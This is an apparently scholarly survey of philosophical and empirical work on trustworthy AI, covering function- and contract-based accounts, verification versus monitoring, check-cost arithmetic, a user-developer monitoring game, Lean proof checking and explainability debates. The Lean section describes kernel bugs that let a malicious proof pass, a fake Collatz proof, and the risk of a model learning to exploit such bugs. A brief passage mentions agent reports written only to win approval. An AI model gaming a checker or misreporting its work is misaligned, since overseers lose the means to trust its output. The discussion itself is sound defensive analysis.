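### Simion and Kelp on function

Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, define trustworthiness as a disposition to fulfil one's obligations, and they think that AI systems acquire obligations from their functions. For comparison, a heart's function is to pump blood, so it ought to beat at a certain rate, and it is malfunctioning if it doesn't. Trustworthiness in this sense doesn't require good will or a virtuous character, so a machine can be trustworthy.

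A system can have a design function, which comes from what its designers intended, and an etiological function, which comes from a history of success. Knives have the etiological function of cutting because earlier knives benefited people by cutting things, which helps explain why there are still knives. Where the two functions conflict, the etiological function overrides the design function.

Suppose a company designs a cancer-detection system that can't recognise the simplest, most common tumours. The system works as designed, but finding such tumours is part of why cancer-detection systems continue to exist, so this one fails in its etiological function and is less trustworthy than a normal one. Simion and Kelp use this case to argue against the idea that an AI system's commitments come from its design, which they think is the most natural way to extend Katherine Hawley's account of trustworthiness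 to machines. They also object that Hawley's account lets people be trustworthy by avoiding commitments they might not keep. On that account, a self-driving car that never committed to taking anyone anywhere could count as trustworthy even though it would be useless.

Purposes also determine which obligations count. When somebody calls Ann a trustworthy physician, which parts of her work matter depends partly on whether the speakers are her patients or the hospital's stakeholders. The context also determines how strong her disposition to fulfil each obligation must be. By the same reasoning, a loan officer could be right to say a credit model is trustworthy while an applicant could be right to say it is not.

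Simion and Kelp think their account explains why a property belongs among the requirements for trustworthy AI, which official lists leave unexplained. A credit-scoring system plausibly has an obligation to be explainable, because people whose mortgage applications fail need to know why in order to improve their scores. A diagnostic system may have no such obligation to patients, because a layperson would understand little of the explanation in complicated cases.

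The claim about credit scoring is open to doubt, even on its own terms. A lender might keep a model because it reduces losses, even if it never explains a refusal to anyone. An obligation to explain would then have to come separately from the law or public pressure, unless these are part of the reason such models stay in use. Fairness to a small group raises the same problem, because a bank may lose very little when its model misjudges the group's members. A history of success for lenders supports the officer's trust domain much better than the applicant's.

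### Objections to the function-based account

Carter (2023), in *Simion and Kelp on trustworthy AI*, accepts that the account works for cancer detection, where the system's function is to represent the world accurately. But many systems have other functions. AlphaCode, Google DeepMind's code-writing system, is meant to produce useful solutions, and YouTube's recommender is meant to keep people watching. If every function creates obligations that bear on trustworthiness, a recommender that steers viewers to conspiracy theories is maximally trustworthy as long as it is as good as possible at keeping them watching. If only representational functions count, the recommender fails the test, but AlphaCode wrongly fails it too.

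In *Trustworthy AI* (2024), Kelp and Simion reply that every function counts, and that the result is less odd than it looks. Their account concerns trustworthiness to do a particular thing. The recommender may be entirely trustworthy to keep people watching, but it isn't trustworthy to prevent conspiracy theories, which was never its function. They compare it to a trustworthy gang member, who can be relied on to kill when the boss orders it. Moral norms give people reasons to use the recommender cautiously, modify it or avoid it, but don't affect how trustworthy it is.

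The reply is consistent, but it doesn't help somebody who uses YouTube to learn about climate change. She needs the recommended videos to be accurate, and the system's function of holding her attention provides no standard of accuracy. She must still include accuracy in her trust domain, or check the videos against something else. Carter gives a similar example from early 2023, when people were already using ChatGPT to find facts although OpenAI had optimised it for conversational fluency. Those people needed accurate answers just as much as later users, even if accuracy has since become one of chatbots' etiological functions because chatbots now survive partly by giving correct answers.

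Kelp and Simion also discuss another critic's proposal to derive an AI system's obligations from the norms that should govern the social practices it takes part in. A credit model would then be subject to the norms of lending, which might well include fairness. They object that a practice can itself serve unjust ends, and that machines play human-like roles in practices such as manufacturing without becoming subject to moral norms. But for deciding what an applicant needs, it is enough that the bank is subject to moral norms, whether or not the model is.

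In *The Trustworthiness of AI*, Choi questions the link between trustworthiness and obligation, using the example of two navigation devices that are equally disposed to guide vehicles well, only one of which has an obligation to do so. The device without the obligation seems at least as trustworthy, and perhaps more so, since it does more than it has to. Kelp and Simion reply that, on most theories of acts beyond the call of duty, there is still some kind of obligation to perform them. They also test the intuition on two nurseries with identical records, one of which gives the children a sticker at the end of the week. A parent could reasonably prefer the nursery with the stickers without finding it more trustworthy.

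Choi also doubts that functions create obligations. A bioengineer might create a human being whose mind is set on navigating vehicles and who survives because she is good at it. That person would have no obligation to navigate, so it is hard to see why a satnav would. Kelp and Simion reply that a device ought to fulfil its function only when it is working normally in normal conditions, so a satnav that nobody ever installs in a car violates no obligation. Their reply narrows the supposed obligation but doesn't explain where it comes from, which was Choi's point. A driver doesn't have to settle this dispute, because she needs correct directions whichever side is right.

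Song (2023), in *Network of AI and trustworthy*, holds that a trustworthy AI requires reliable technology and trustworthy people around it. Kelp and Simion object that such a network can produce systemic injustice even when everyone in it has good will and every component is reliable. For example, a bank with kind officers and a model that predicts defaults well could still shut out a neighbourhood where past discrimination left people with thin credit records. A resident would need to know how the whole lending process treated people like her.

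### Contracts

Jacovi and colleagues base the standard on agreements. Borrowing from Hawley and Jonathan Tallant, they treat all human trust in AI as contractual, meaning that the person believes the model will uphold some explicit or implicit commitment about behaviour. A model is trustworthy to a contract if it can maintain it. A person trusts the model to that contract if she perceives it as trustworthy in this sense and accepts vulnerability to what it does, so trust requires a perceived risk.

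Contracts include the conditions of use, so a promise that a model will classify medical samples accurately has to specify which samples it covers. A contract doesn't have to match the task that developers trained the model to do. The same classifier might reveal strong correlations that help researchers look for causes, even if it were useless for classification. Jacovi and colleagues suggest that each of the European Commission's requirements for trustworthy AI, which include privacy, fairness and accountability, can provide useful contracts. They chose the word "contract" partly because it implies an obligation on the developer.

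This suits the applicant better than an appeal to function. "The model will not score me lower because of my race" is a commitment that a bank could make and an auditor could test, whatever the bank bought the model for. Implicit contracts are harder. If she can create one just by assuming it exists, the bank is bound by anything she expects, but if the bank has to agree to it, she may have no contract on the points she cares about most. Jacovi and colleagues recognize the danger that users will assume contracts the developer doesn't uphold, and they want developers to state which contracts their models maintain.

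Their definition also makes trust depend on the risks a person perceives. Under this definition, an applicant can't trust the bank's model to keep her bank statements out of another company's training data if she has never imagined they could end up there. That behaviour still belongs to her trust domain if she would have refused terms that allowed her statements to be used this way. Anyone drafting contracts for applicants should therefore start from what the applicants' purposes depend on, not only from the worries they report.

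A system's identity can depend on both its function and its contracts. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) defines trustworthiness as the capability to uphold commitments, or contracts, that ensure correct functioning, and calls a system's collection of these contracts its "trustworthiness profile". *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) uses the profile to decide when a system remains the same system over time: it must keep the same function, profile and level of trustworthiness. Adding fairness constraints to a triage system, which ranks patients by urgency, changes the profile, so by this criterion the hospital now has a different system. A nurse who keeps using it for the same purpose would still have a reason to ask whether evidence from before the change applies to it.

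Functions and contracts also give a user some evidence, because companies tend to test what they sell and keep promises that a court could enforce. But the user may need things that neither covers.

### Unintended and misjudged purposes

A landlord who uses credit scores to choose tenants who will look after a flat is in the same position as the cyclist with a navigation app made for cars. Suppose that the scores predict loan defaults very well and nobody designed them to predict anything else. The landlord is relying on a link between repaying loans and looking after a flat that the model's maker has never claimed or tested. If the scores turn out to be useless for choosing tenants, the landlord has little to complain about but still has a damaged flat.

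Nickel argues that designers should give users evidence of trustworthiness, but he has in mind technologies that are plausibly trustworthy for certain "reasonable aims" of the user. That limit makes sense for the maker's responsibility (discussed in "Verification that others carry out for the user"). The trust domain should not have the same limit, because the landlord's kitchen is at risk whether or not the user's aim was reasonable.

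Users can also be wrong about what their purpose requires. An officer may think she only needs a model with a good record over the last five years, when she actually needs one that will still work after interest rates double. She can leave something important off her list without noticing, which is one reason to have someone more experienced review it.

The trust domain is harder to set when the user has misjudged her own purpose. Suppose a banker says she wants as few defaults as possible. A model that refused every applicant would produce none, but the bank would soon close. She obviously wanted profitable lending, and would say so on hearing the result. The parent who asks for better marks is a less obvious case. A tutor that simply supplies the answers might raise the homework marks all year while the child learns nothing. The parent may have wanted the child to learn, but she may really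 have wanted the marks, perhaps to get the child into a particular school. The safest course is to describe the likely result to the user and accept the purpose she then endorses, because if someone else decides what she wants, the trust domain will be based on that person's judgment.

Some systems, such as general chatbots, have no fixed purpose to start from. "AI systems with many uses, and systems that act for the user" discusses these systems.

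### Harmful purposes and people who never chose the system

A well-defined purpose can be wicked. Suppose a loan officer wants to deny loans to an ethnic minority without getting caught. He needs scores that correlate closely with ethnicity but appear to depend on something innocent, such as postcodes. Those behaviours meet both conditions for his trust domain, because his plan depends on them and he won't check each score.

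Kelp and Simion's gang member example suggests how to handle the case. The officer's trust domain describes what he depends on, but this gives the bank no reason to supply it and gives everyone else a strong reason not to. Evidence that the model was trustworthy for his purpose would be evidence against its trustworthiness for every applicant from the minority.

The definition of a trust domain includes harmful purposes so that an auditor investigating how somebody might abuse the model can describe what the abuser would need from it. The auditor can then look for the behaviours that a dishonest officer, for example, would depend on.

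The applicant may not be a user at all, because the bank uses the model to score her. Jacovi and colleagues include applicants in their example, but only "if they have a choice as to whether to use the AI model". Many applicants have no choice, and some don't know that a model is involved.

Nickel discusses people in this position, such as somebody who finds a nuclear power plant being built near her long-time home. She may be disposed to rely on the plant, in the sense that she stays in her house, but she might not rely on it if she had a fully adequate choice. He also describes a 2007 paper on electronic voting in the United Arab Emirates, where the voters were an electoral college of several thousand appointed citizens, more than four-fifths of them men. The paper suggested that the clearest sign of voters' trust might be that nobody had asked for a recount and no incidents of fraud had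 been recorded. Nickel points out that it didn't consider how citizens who weren't allowed to vote felt about the system.

He concludes that putting up with a system has little to do with trusting it. A more useful test is whether people would choose the system if they had a real alternative, and whether they would feel entitled to safe, fair and private performance from it. This test provides a separate standard for people who can't opt out, though it relies on guessing what they would choose in a situation they have never been in.

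The user's trust domain can protect the applicant and the plant's neighbour if it includes "no harm to others" among the conditions the user takes for granted. That works for the officer only if he cares about applicants. If he doesn't, he has no objection to unfair scores, and his trust domain won't include the condition. The applicant and the neighbour therefore need trust domains of their own. Both have purposes that depend on a system they can't check, and the definition can cover them if "user" includes anyone in that position, whether or not they chose the system.

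People affected by an AI system they did not choose will have requirements that a willing customer could do without. A shopper who dislikes a recommendation can go to another website. A loan officer could use a bank's model for years without needing to challenge a decision or get a mistake corrected, but a person refused a loan by the only local bank needs a workable way to do both. *I hope we don't do to trust what advertising has done* calls these contestability and redress.

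## How checking a system fits with trusting it

A bookkeeper uses an AI system that reads the amounts on suppliers' invoices and pays them. If she checks every amount against the invoice before the payment goes out, the amounts are not in her trust domain, because she never acts on them unchecked. If she checks none, she looks careless. It can seem that she must choose between trusting the system and being careful with it.

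### A puzzle about careful users

The choice seems forced because of a short argument:

1. To trust a system is to rely on it without checking it.
2. A careful user checks a system before trusting it.
3. So a careful user never trusts a system, because her checking rules out trust.

Many philosophers accept that trust rules out checking. This follows from Nguyen's account of trust as an unquestioning attitude, and Baltes, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development*, find that philosophers often link trust to "anti-monitoring". On this view, other people can disappoint someone who watches their every move, but they can't betray her. Psychologists tend to be less strict. An influential 1995 definition by Mayer and colleagues describes trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party "irrespective of the ability to monitor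 or control that other party". Careful users also check a system before they rely on it, since someone who relies on it without any evidence is merely lucky if it works.

The argument fails because it uses "check" in two different senses. Before the bookkeeper let the system pay anyone, she ran it on 1,000 of last year's invoices, for which she already knew the correct amounts, and it made three mistakes. That was verification, which means getting good enough evidence, given the stakes, that a system behaves as the user needs. Comparing today's amount with today's invoice would be monitoring, which means checking each piece of the system's work while relying on it. Being careful requires verification beforehand, and trust, on the philosophers' view, excludes monitoring, so the bookkeeper can be careful by verifying the system in January and still trust it in February.

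The bookkeeper's evidence will go out of date. Ferrario, Loi and Viganò (2019), in *In AI We Trust Incrementally*, point out that developers retrain many AI systems, some of them with every new piece of data, so a system may treat the same customer differently on different days. They suggest that a program that learns is less trustworthy than one that doesn't, unless someone controls the learning well enough. The bookkeeper should therefore repeat her test after an update, or when a big supplier redesigns its invoices.

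Being able to verify something is also different from having verified it. Suppose the system stores a picture of the part of each invoice it read. The bookkeeper can look at any of these pictures, though she seldom does. She can use them to settle a supplier's complaint in a minute, and the system's maker knows that a customer could use them to catch a bad product. But if nobody ever looks at the pictures, they are no evidence that the amounts are right.

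Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, makes a similar demand of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for people. Suppose a coding agent reports that it resolved a clash between two versions of a file by keeping the newer one. The report may be accurate, or it may only be the kind of sentence that gets approval. If the agent adds that the older version still referred to a part of the program that no longer exists, anyone with access to the files can check that claim. Lumbroso calls a reason legible if another person can read it, contestable if it comes with a statement of what would overturn it, and verifiable if someone can check it against what the agent does.

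Where a reason falls on this scale depends on the reader. Lumbroso had AI systems build a mobile app. He could test whether the app did what he asked, but he didn't know the programming language, so he could only read and question their reasons for writing the code as they did. He presents the episode as an illustration and did not compare it with a project run differently.

### Control and vigilance

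Ferrario and colleagues built a model of trust that allows for past checking. Its central term is control, which means deliberately collecting or processing further information about whether someone or something is reliable. A person has simple trust in a system if she is willing to rely on it for some goal and plans to do so without control. She has reflective trust if she believes that the system is trustworthy, meaning that it has properties that give her good reason to rely on it without control. Combining the two gives four cases:

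| | Willing to rely without control | Not willing |
|---|---|---|
| **Believes it is trustworthy** | Paradigmatic trust | Deviant reflective trust |
| **Doesn't believe this** | Deviant simple trust | No trust |

A tourist has deviant simple trust if they follow a stranger's hand gestures to a hotel without having any view about the stranger. Ferrario and colleagues illustrate deviant reflective trust with two co-workers whose countries have been at war. Each has good evidence that the other is trustworthy and believes it, but neither can stop checking on the other.

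Because the definition of control includes the word "further", a user can check a system carefully and still trust it afterward. Ferrario and colleagues describe a project manager whose company has put time and effort into evaluating a team of consultants. They say this past control is compatible with paradigmatic trust, as long as the manager stops controlling the team on the occasion in question. The bookkeeper is in the same position after her test.

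In the example, a data scientist has paradigmatic trust in a prediction system she helped design, as far as its predictions go. But she knows too little about the company's business to judge whether the predictions will help it, so she may have only deviant simple trust in the same system to achieve that goal. Her verification covers only part of what the company needs from the system.

The model's definition of trust is still too demanding if we read it strictly. A bookkeeper who plans to read complaints from suppliers doesn't simply trust the system by this definition, because she plans to process further information about its reliability. Yet hardly anyone would want her to ignore the complaints.

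*Caveat usor* deals with this problem by adding vigilance to trust. A vigilant user is ready to suspend her unquestioning attitude, at least temporarily, when signs of malfunction appear. This readiness is compatible with trust, but actively searching for such signs would not be. A judgement that an AI system is trustworthy can be wrong however well the system is designed, so *Caveat usor* holds that nobody should trust one blindly. The title means "let the user beware", after the Roman law principle that a buyer should beware.

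This fits the bookkeeper's handling of complaints, but it works less well for failures that give no sign. If the system leaves an amount blank, she will notice. If it reads $1,840 as $1,340, the payment looks like any other, and if it reads $1,340 as $1,840, the supplier may not complain. Chatbots can also fail without any sign. Magnus's *On trusting chatbots* surveys the strategies people use to judge more familiar sources and argues that chatbots present a new challenge. A clumsy style or an obvious slip may warn a reader about a careless website, but a chatbot can write a false answer as fluently as a true one.

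A user can find silent failures only by looking for them. The bookkeeper might pick one invoice in twenty at random and compare it with its payment. By the standard in *Caveat usor*, she isn't trusting the system while she does this, and perhaps we should accept that she trusts it on and off. The amounts remain in her trust domain because she still acts on nineteen out of twenty without checking them.

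### When a check is worth its cost

How much the bookkeeper should monitor depends on what the checks cost and what they save. In the simplest case, a check catches every error in time. Let *c* be the cost of a check, *p* the probability that an amount is wrong and *L* the loss from a wrong payment. She loses *pL* on average if she doesn't check, and each check costs her *c*, so she should check when *pL* is greater than *c*.

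Suppose that a wrong payment costs her $500 and comparing an amount with its invoice takes $4 of her time. The average loss from not checking equals the cost of checking when *p* is 4/500, or 0.8%. She found three mistakes in 1,000 during her test, a rate of 0.3%, so an unchecked invoice costs her about $1.50 on average and she can skip the check. At an error rate of 2%, the average loss would be $10, and she should check every invoice.

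She can do better by dividing the invoices into groups. If all three mistakes were among 60 handwritten invoices, the error rate for those is 5% and the average loss is $25. She should check the handwritten ones and let the printed ones through. Very large invoices need separate treatment too. If an error would cost $50,000, the threshold falls to 0.008%. ("Whether test results are enough or users need explanations" discusses how many tests it takes to show that an error rate is that low.)

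In practice, checks miss some errors. If a tired bookkeeper catches only half of them, each check saves half as much and the threshold doubles to 1.6%. A worse check is therefore worth making less often, even though more errors get through. The rule is based on average losses, so a small firm that a single wrong payment could bankrupt should check even at error rates well below the threshold.

The costs also affect whether to use the system at all. Suppose it saves the bookkeeper $3 of typing per invoice. If it is so unreliable that she has to spend $4 checking each amount, she would be better off typing.

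Ferrario and colleagues don't give this formula, but they think an assessment of trustworthiness should take account of its inputs, which are the probability of success, the benefit of success, the harm from failure and the cost of control. They also distinguish epistemic reasons for trusting, which are evidence that the system is trustworthy, from pragmatic reasons, which come from the user's need to trust something. The cost of control is a pragmatic reason, and they consider it the most common one when people deal with AI. If checking an invoice took an hour instead of a few minutes, the bookkeeper would have a stronger reason to leave it unchecked, but the amounts would be no more accurate.

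*Alignment Debt* (Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys, 2025) reports a survey of 411 AI users in Kenya and Nigeria, most of whom said they check AI outputs at least sometimes. Of the respondents who had run into unreliable or locally irrelevant answers, 91.5% said they verified what the AI told them, compared with 80.8% of the others, a difference unlikely to arise by chance (*p* = 0.037). Respondents who had more kinds of problems also tended to consult more sources, but the correlation was weak (0.147).

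The percentages include everyone who reported verifying any outputs, so they don't measure what share of answers people check. The survey also can't show whether people check more because they have seen bad answers or find more bad answers because they check.

Oyemike and colleagues treat this checking as work that a badly fitting system pushes onto its users. They note that slow connections, expensive mobile data and a shortage of local reference material make answers harder to verify. Under the cost rule, such users may face both a higher *p* and a higher *c*. A student in rural Kenya might sensibly leave an answer unchecked even when it is risky enough that a student with fast, free internet would check it.

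Records of what people do with AI outputs are a poor substitute for surveys of trust. Baltes and colleagues criticise studies of coding assistants for measuring trust by the share of suggestions programmers accept. A programmer may accept a suggestion after reading every line, or accept it unread so she can finish work sooner. Many developers use these assistants while distrusting their accuracy.

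### What developers do when users stop checking

The cost rule treats the error rate as fixed, but the company that makes the system decides how much to spend on safety, and it may spend less if its customers never check the system. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) studies this with evolutionary game theory, in which successful strategies spread because others copy them. The paper defines trust as reduced monitoring.

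In their game, a user and a developer meet for ten rounds. The developer offers either a safe system, which costs it 0.5 per round, or an unsafe one, which may bring a penalty. The developer gains 4 whenever the user adopts the system. A user gains 4 from adopting a safe system and loses 0.8 from adopting an unsafe one. Users can follow five strategies. The table gives the average payoff per round when monitoring costs 0.5 and the penalty is only 0.1, worked out from the formulas of Bashir and colleagues:

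| What the user does | User's payoff: safe / unsafe system | Developer's payoff: safe / unsafe system |
|---|---|---|
| Always adopts, never monitors | 4 / −0.8 | 3.5 / 3.9 |
| Never adopts | 0 / 0 | −0.5 / 0 |
| Adopts at first, monitors every round, stops adopting if the system is unsafe | 3.5 / −0.58 | 3.5 / 0.39 |
| The same, but after three safe rounds monitors only a quarter of the time | 3.76 / −0.58 | 3.5 / 0.39 |
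| The same, but after three unsafe rounds stays away and monitors only a quarter of the time | 3.5 / −0.32 | 3.5 / 0.39 |

When developers are safe, users do best if they don't monitor, so each user is tempted to stop. Once enough have stopped, a developer earns more by being unsafe (3.9 instead of 3.5). Against users who monitor, an unsafe developer earns only 0.39, because those users leave after the first round.

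Bashir and colleagues simulated behavior over time with the penalty at 0.1, well below the cost of safety. When the monitoring cost was low, developers quickly became safe. At a monitoring cost of 0.5, behavior cycled: users monitored less, developers cut corners, and users monitored more again. At a cost of 1, most users at first adopted without monitoring, developers took advantage of them, and adoption collapsed.

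In a second set of simulations, users and developers learned by trial and error instead of copying others. Safe development then survived higher monitoring costs, because a few users always kept monitoring. It died out when the cost reached 2, but when users and developers experimented more often, 56% of developers were still safe at that cost.

The mathematical analysis yields three simple states in which such a population can settle:

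- Nobody adopts and developers are unsafe. This state is stable if unsafe systems do users net harm.
- Everybody adopts unsafe systems. This is stable if the systems still do users some good and the penalty is smaller than the cost of safety.
- Everybody adopts safe systems. This is stable if the penalty is greater than the cost of safety.

The users who vary their monitoring don't change this list, but they do affect which state the population reaches and how fast.

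Bashir and colleagues conclude that regulation alone isn't enough and that some monitoring must be practical for users. Their analysis supports a slightly stronger role for regulation. If the penalty exceeds the cost of safety, a state in which all developers build safe systems and all users adopt them is stable, even though nobody monitors. But in the game, any unsafe developer whose system people adopt is penalised automatically. A real regulator would first have to learn that the system was unsafe, so somebody would still need to check. The game also assumes that monitoring always reveals the truth and that all users face the same costs. It shows how incentives could push developers towards safety or away from it, but includes no data on whether they do.

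The game suggests that the cost rule undervalues the bookkeeper's checks. A check that costs her $4 and saves her $3 is not worthwhile for her alone, but it may be worthwhile for the system's customers as a whole if it helps keep the maker honest.

### Proofs that a computer can check

If a check takes little effort and is almost never wrong, a user can make it every time and take a large part of the system's behaviour out of her trust domain. The clearest example comes from mathematics. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an internal AI model, with results on 372 problems. It withdrew three of them the next day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on.

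Anyone who uses an ordinary written proof without working through it depends on every line, since one wrong sign can invalidate the result. About 45% of the manuscripts came with code in Lean, a programming language in which mathematicians write definitions, theorems and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check each step. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) points out that the three withdrawn manuscripts had no such code. All three failed because of the same error, so they are weak evidence that manuscripts without code are worse in general. But Lean would have rejected the faulty step if someone had tried to write the argument in it.

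To accept a theorem as true when it has a complete Lean proof, a reader needs to trust only that the checker is correct and that the formal statement it checked matches the theorem the reader has in mind. The proof itself can be millions of lines long and come from a system that nobody understands.

This kind of check has also become much easier. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, explains that recent advances in AI allow mathematicians to verify their own papers in Lean, and links to instructions for anyone who subscribes to a leading AI model. Some proofs still take a lot of computing power to check. When Anthropic produced a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, it asked the Xena blogger to look at the 13 million lines of code. His computer ran out of memory. He refused to vouch for the work until he had seen the code run, so Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor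 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

#### Matching the statement to the theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more. Xena gives a two-line Lean version that looks right but is false. It covers all natural numbers, which in Lean include zero, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a counterexample. Lean accepts the statement as well formed, even though it has no valid proof.

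Mistakes that make a statement too easy are more dangerous, because a correct proof of the wrong theorem will pass. If someone accidentally required *n* to be both at least 3 and less than 2, the theorem would be trivially true because no such number exists.

The reader must also check that the code covers the paper's main result. Xena counts 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, and for about 38 of them the code doesn't state the main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did. For example, one paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question from 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. A reader who saw only that the paper "comes with Lean code" would think her trust domain was much smaller than it is.

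An expert can usually compare the two statements quickly, but not always. The classification of finite simple groups is a famously long theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The company Axiom has produced a Lean proof of it, and the definitions needed to state the theorem are in around 5,600 lines of AI-generated code. Xena's post says that its author hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked all of them carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is correct is that Axiom's code proves it, presumably because a wrong definition would tend to make the theorem false and so impossible to prove.

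Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of research papers that AI has translated into Lean, warns that people still need to verify that the formal statements are faithful to the originals, even though Lean has checked the proofs.

#### Trusting the checker

Lean checks proofs with a small program called the kernel. Lean's chief architect, de Moura, emphasises in *Lean* (2026) that people can export proofs and check them independently. Because thousands of proofs depend on the same kernel, testing it benefits the readers of all of them, whereas finding a mistake on page 60 of an ordinary proof helps only the readers of that proof.

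Proofs from an unfamiliar source need extra precautions, because the code might tamper with the check. The Lean manual describes a tool called Comparator, which runs the code in a sealed-off environment, replays the proof in the kernel and compares the theorem with a trusted copy of the statement. According to Lean's package index, Comparator guarantees that the proof is of the trusted statement, uses only permitted axioms and passes the kernel's check, provided that certain assumptions hold, including that the kernel is correct.

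That assumption has failed. In July 2026, Lean (2026) announced a fix for a bug that let a malicious program make the kernel accept a proof of anything, even a contradiction. Comparator did not prevent this. The independent checker nanoda did not have the same bug, but Ramana Kumar, who discovered it, showed that a single proof could exploit both the kernel bug and a separate flaw in nanoda. Lean's September release fixed three more such bugs, which developers had found by using AI to attack the kernel.

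These bugs matter more for AI-written proofs than for human ones. A mathematician is unlikely to hit on such a bug by accident, but a model trained to get proofs past the checker might learn to exploit one. Kumar used the July bug to produce a fake proof of the unsolved Collatz conjecture. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, a post about a wager, reports that everyone who reviewed the fake, including Anthropic's model Claude, could see that it cheated. The post still predicts that within a year a false proof will survive scrutiny by both people and AI, though the other party to the bet disagrees. A reader can guard against this by running a proof through both Lean's kernel and nanoda, since a false proof would then have to get past both.

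## Whether test results are enough or users need explanations

A reader can accept a long Lean proof without understanding the AI model that wrote it, because a checker goes through every step. No such checker exists for medical diagnoses. Suppose a clinic photographs a patient's mole and an AI system classifies it as harmless. The patient can't confirm this by looking at the photograph. Her doctor can confirm it only in part, because the system is often right where doctors are wrong, which is why the clinic bought it. The clinic may have records of how the system did on thousands of earlier moles, but no account of why it classified this one as harmless.

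Such systems are usually opaque, meaning neither their users nor their makers can follow how they reach their outputs. Engineers can read every calculation in a neural network, a program that learns by adjusting a huge number of internal settings. But Buijsman (2026) points out in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* that there are too many calculations for anyone to survey, and that a single one is hard to interpret. Philosophers disagree about whether a good test record is enough for the patient to reasonably trust the result, or whether she needs an explanation first.

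### The argument that trust requires explanations

Von Eschenbach (2021), in *Transparency and the Black Box Problem*, argues that people can't judge a system trustworthy unless it is transparent. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. A person has good reason to trust a system only if she has good reason to believe that it is competent and that it will act on her behalf.
2. Acting on her behalf includes respecting her interests and values, so it matters how and why the system does its work.
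3. She can't judge how and why it does its work without some insight into how it reaches its outputs.
4. Deep-learning systems, which use neural networks with many layers, give nobody that insight.
5. So nobody has good reason to trust them, however accurate they are.

The claim about values comes from the example of a client committed to fighting climate change who gives a broker money to invest. The broker earns a good return by buying shares in coal power. The client has reason to feel betrayed, even though the broker was competent. Von Eschenbach's example of an opaque system is Deep Patient, a neural network trained on 12 years of medical records from 700,000 patients. It predicted illnesses such as diabetes and schizophrenia better than doctors, but researchers couldn't tell a patient which factors were contributing to her illness.

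A common reply is that people are opaque too. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026), which is about soldiers and other people who work alongside AI, argues that humans trust one another in every sense of the word without seeing into one another's heads. Von Eschenbach's answer to this reply is that a complete map of a friend's brain would not help anyone decide whether to trust the friend. People want to know the friend's reasons, and friends can usually give some.

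The step from values to insight is weaker. The client could have found out about the coal by reading the list of her investments, without knowing how the broker thinks. Much of how a system works shows up in its results if somebody looks at the right ones. Buijsman describes a similar argument by the philosopher Maya Krishnan that developers can find and correct discrimination by comparing a model's results for different groups, even if no one can explain the model. But the client can't learn from the list whether the broker will buy coal next year. A broker who avoided coal out of respect for her wishes is a safer choice than one who avoided it because the price was falling, even though their lists look the same today.

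### Baron, Fan and Robertson

In 2025, three philosophers argued in the journal *Philosophy and Technology* about whether users need explanations. In *Trust, Explainability and AI*, Baron (2025) accepts that some kinds of trust plausibly require explanations but argues that the kinds suited to AI do not.

In a radio interview, ABC's *AI, reliability and trust* (2025), Baron argued that trusting someone to feed your cat out of good will towards you is unreasonable unless you have some understanding of why they do it. Present AI systems probably have no mental life that could include good will, so trusting them in this way is a mistake whether or not anyone can explain them. Two more modest kinds of trust remain, which are the unquestioning attitude that Nguyen described and giving a system discretionary authority. The second resembles giving a lawyer power of attorney, because the user lets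 the system make certain decisions and expects it to work as its designers said it should.

Baron thinks a record of success is enough for these. A diagnostic system is accurate if the people it identifies as ill really are ill, and doctors can measure that in Australia, America and Europe without examining how the system works. Baron also considers an alien device, found in a field, that recommends recipes. Over time, the finder discovers that she likes nearly all of them. Nobody can explain the device, even in principle, yet it seems perfectly reasonable for her to keep using it. Baron grants that an explanation would make relying on it easier.

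The example is persuasive partly because dinner is easy to test. The finder tries the device every day and tastes every dish, and a failure spoils only one evening. If the device began to recommend wild mushrooms, she would have good reason to want an explanation, because a deadly mushroom can taste pleasant and cause harm hours later.

Ning Fan replied to Baron in *Explainability Is Necessary for AI's Trustworthiness*. According to Robertson's summary of the dispute in *AI, Trust and Reliability* (2025), Baron claims that people can appropriately trust unexplainable systems if they have enough good evidence from past cases, while Fan claims that opacity disqualifies such systems. Robertson concludes that Baron's case is stronger than Fan thinks.

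A defender of Fan could argue that opacity undermines predictions based on past results, because users can't tell which past cases resemble the next one. That isn't a serious problem for the recipe device, but it can be for a car or a clinic. Even if Fan is right that "trust" is the wrong word, the patient still has to decide whether to go home or have the mole removed.

### Whether anyone can trust the explanations

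Researchers have developed many methods for explaining what opaque systems do. *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (Durán and Pozzi, 2025) describes one called QII, which measures how much each piece of information about a person influences a model's output. Its inventors applied it to "Mr. X", a 23-year-old from Vietnam with $14,000 in capital gains. A model had classified him as having a low income, though only 2.1% of people with gains above $10,000 have one. A bar chart of the influences showed that the main factors were his marital status, relationship and education, although one might have suspected prejudice about where he came from.

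But the chart came from a second program, which might be biased, leave something out, or favour the interests of the bank that paid for it. A third program could explain the second, but it would raise the same doubts. Durán and Pozzi call this the transparency regress. They see two ways to stop it. People can keep adding programs until they reach one they can inspect for themselves, but by then the pile of explanations is useless. Or they can accept one of the programs on faith. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* similarly concludes that explanations are useful only to people who already trust the system in general and the explanations in particular.

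A less drastic solution is to test explanations as well as answers, and to base trust in an explanation on those tests. If the chart is right, changing only Mr. X's marital status should often change the result, whereas changing only his country of origin should rarely do so.

Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, goes further and argues that explanations are neither necessary nor sufficient. Shen ranks people by their access to a model:

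| Level | Access |
|---|---|
| 0 | Doesn't know the model exists |
| 1 | Knows about it and can see or run a few examples |
| 2 | Can run it at will on any data |
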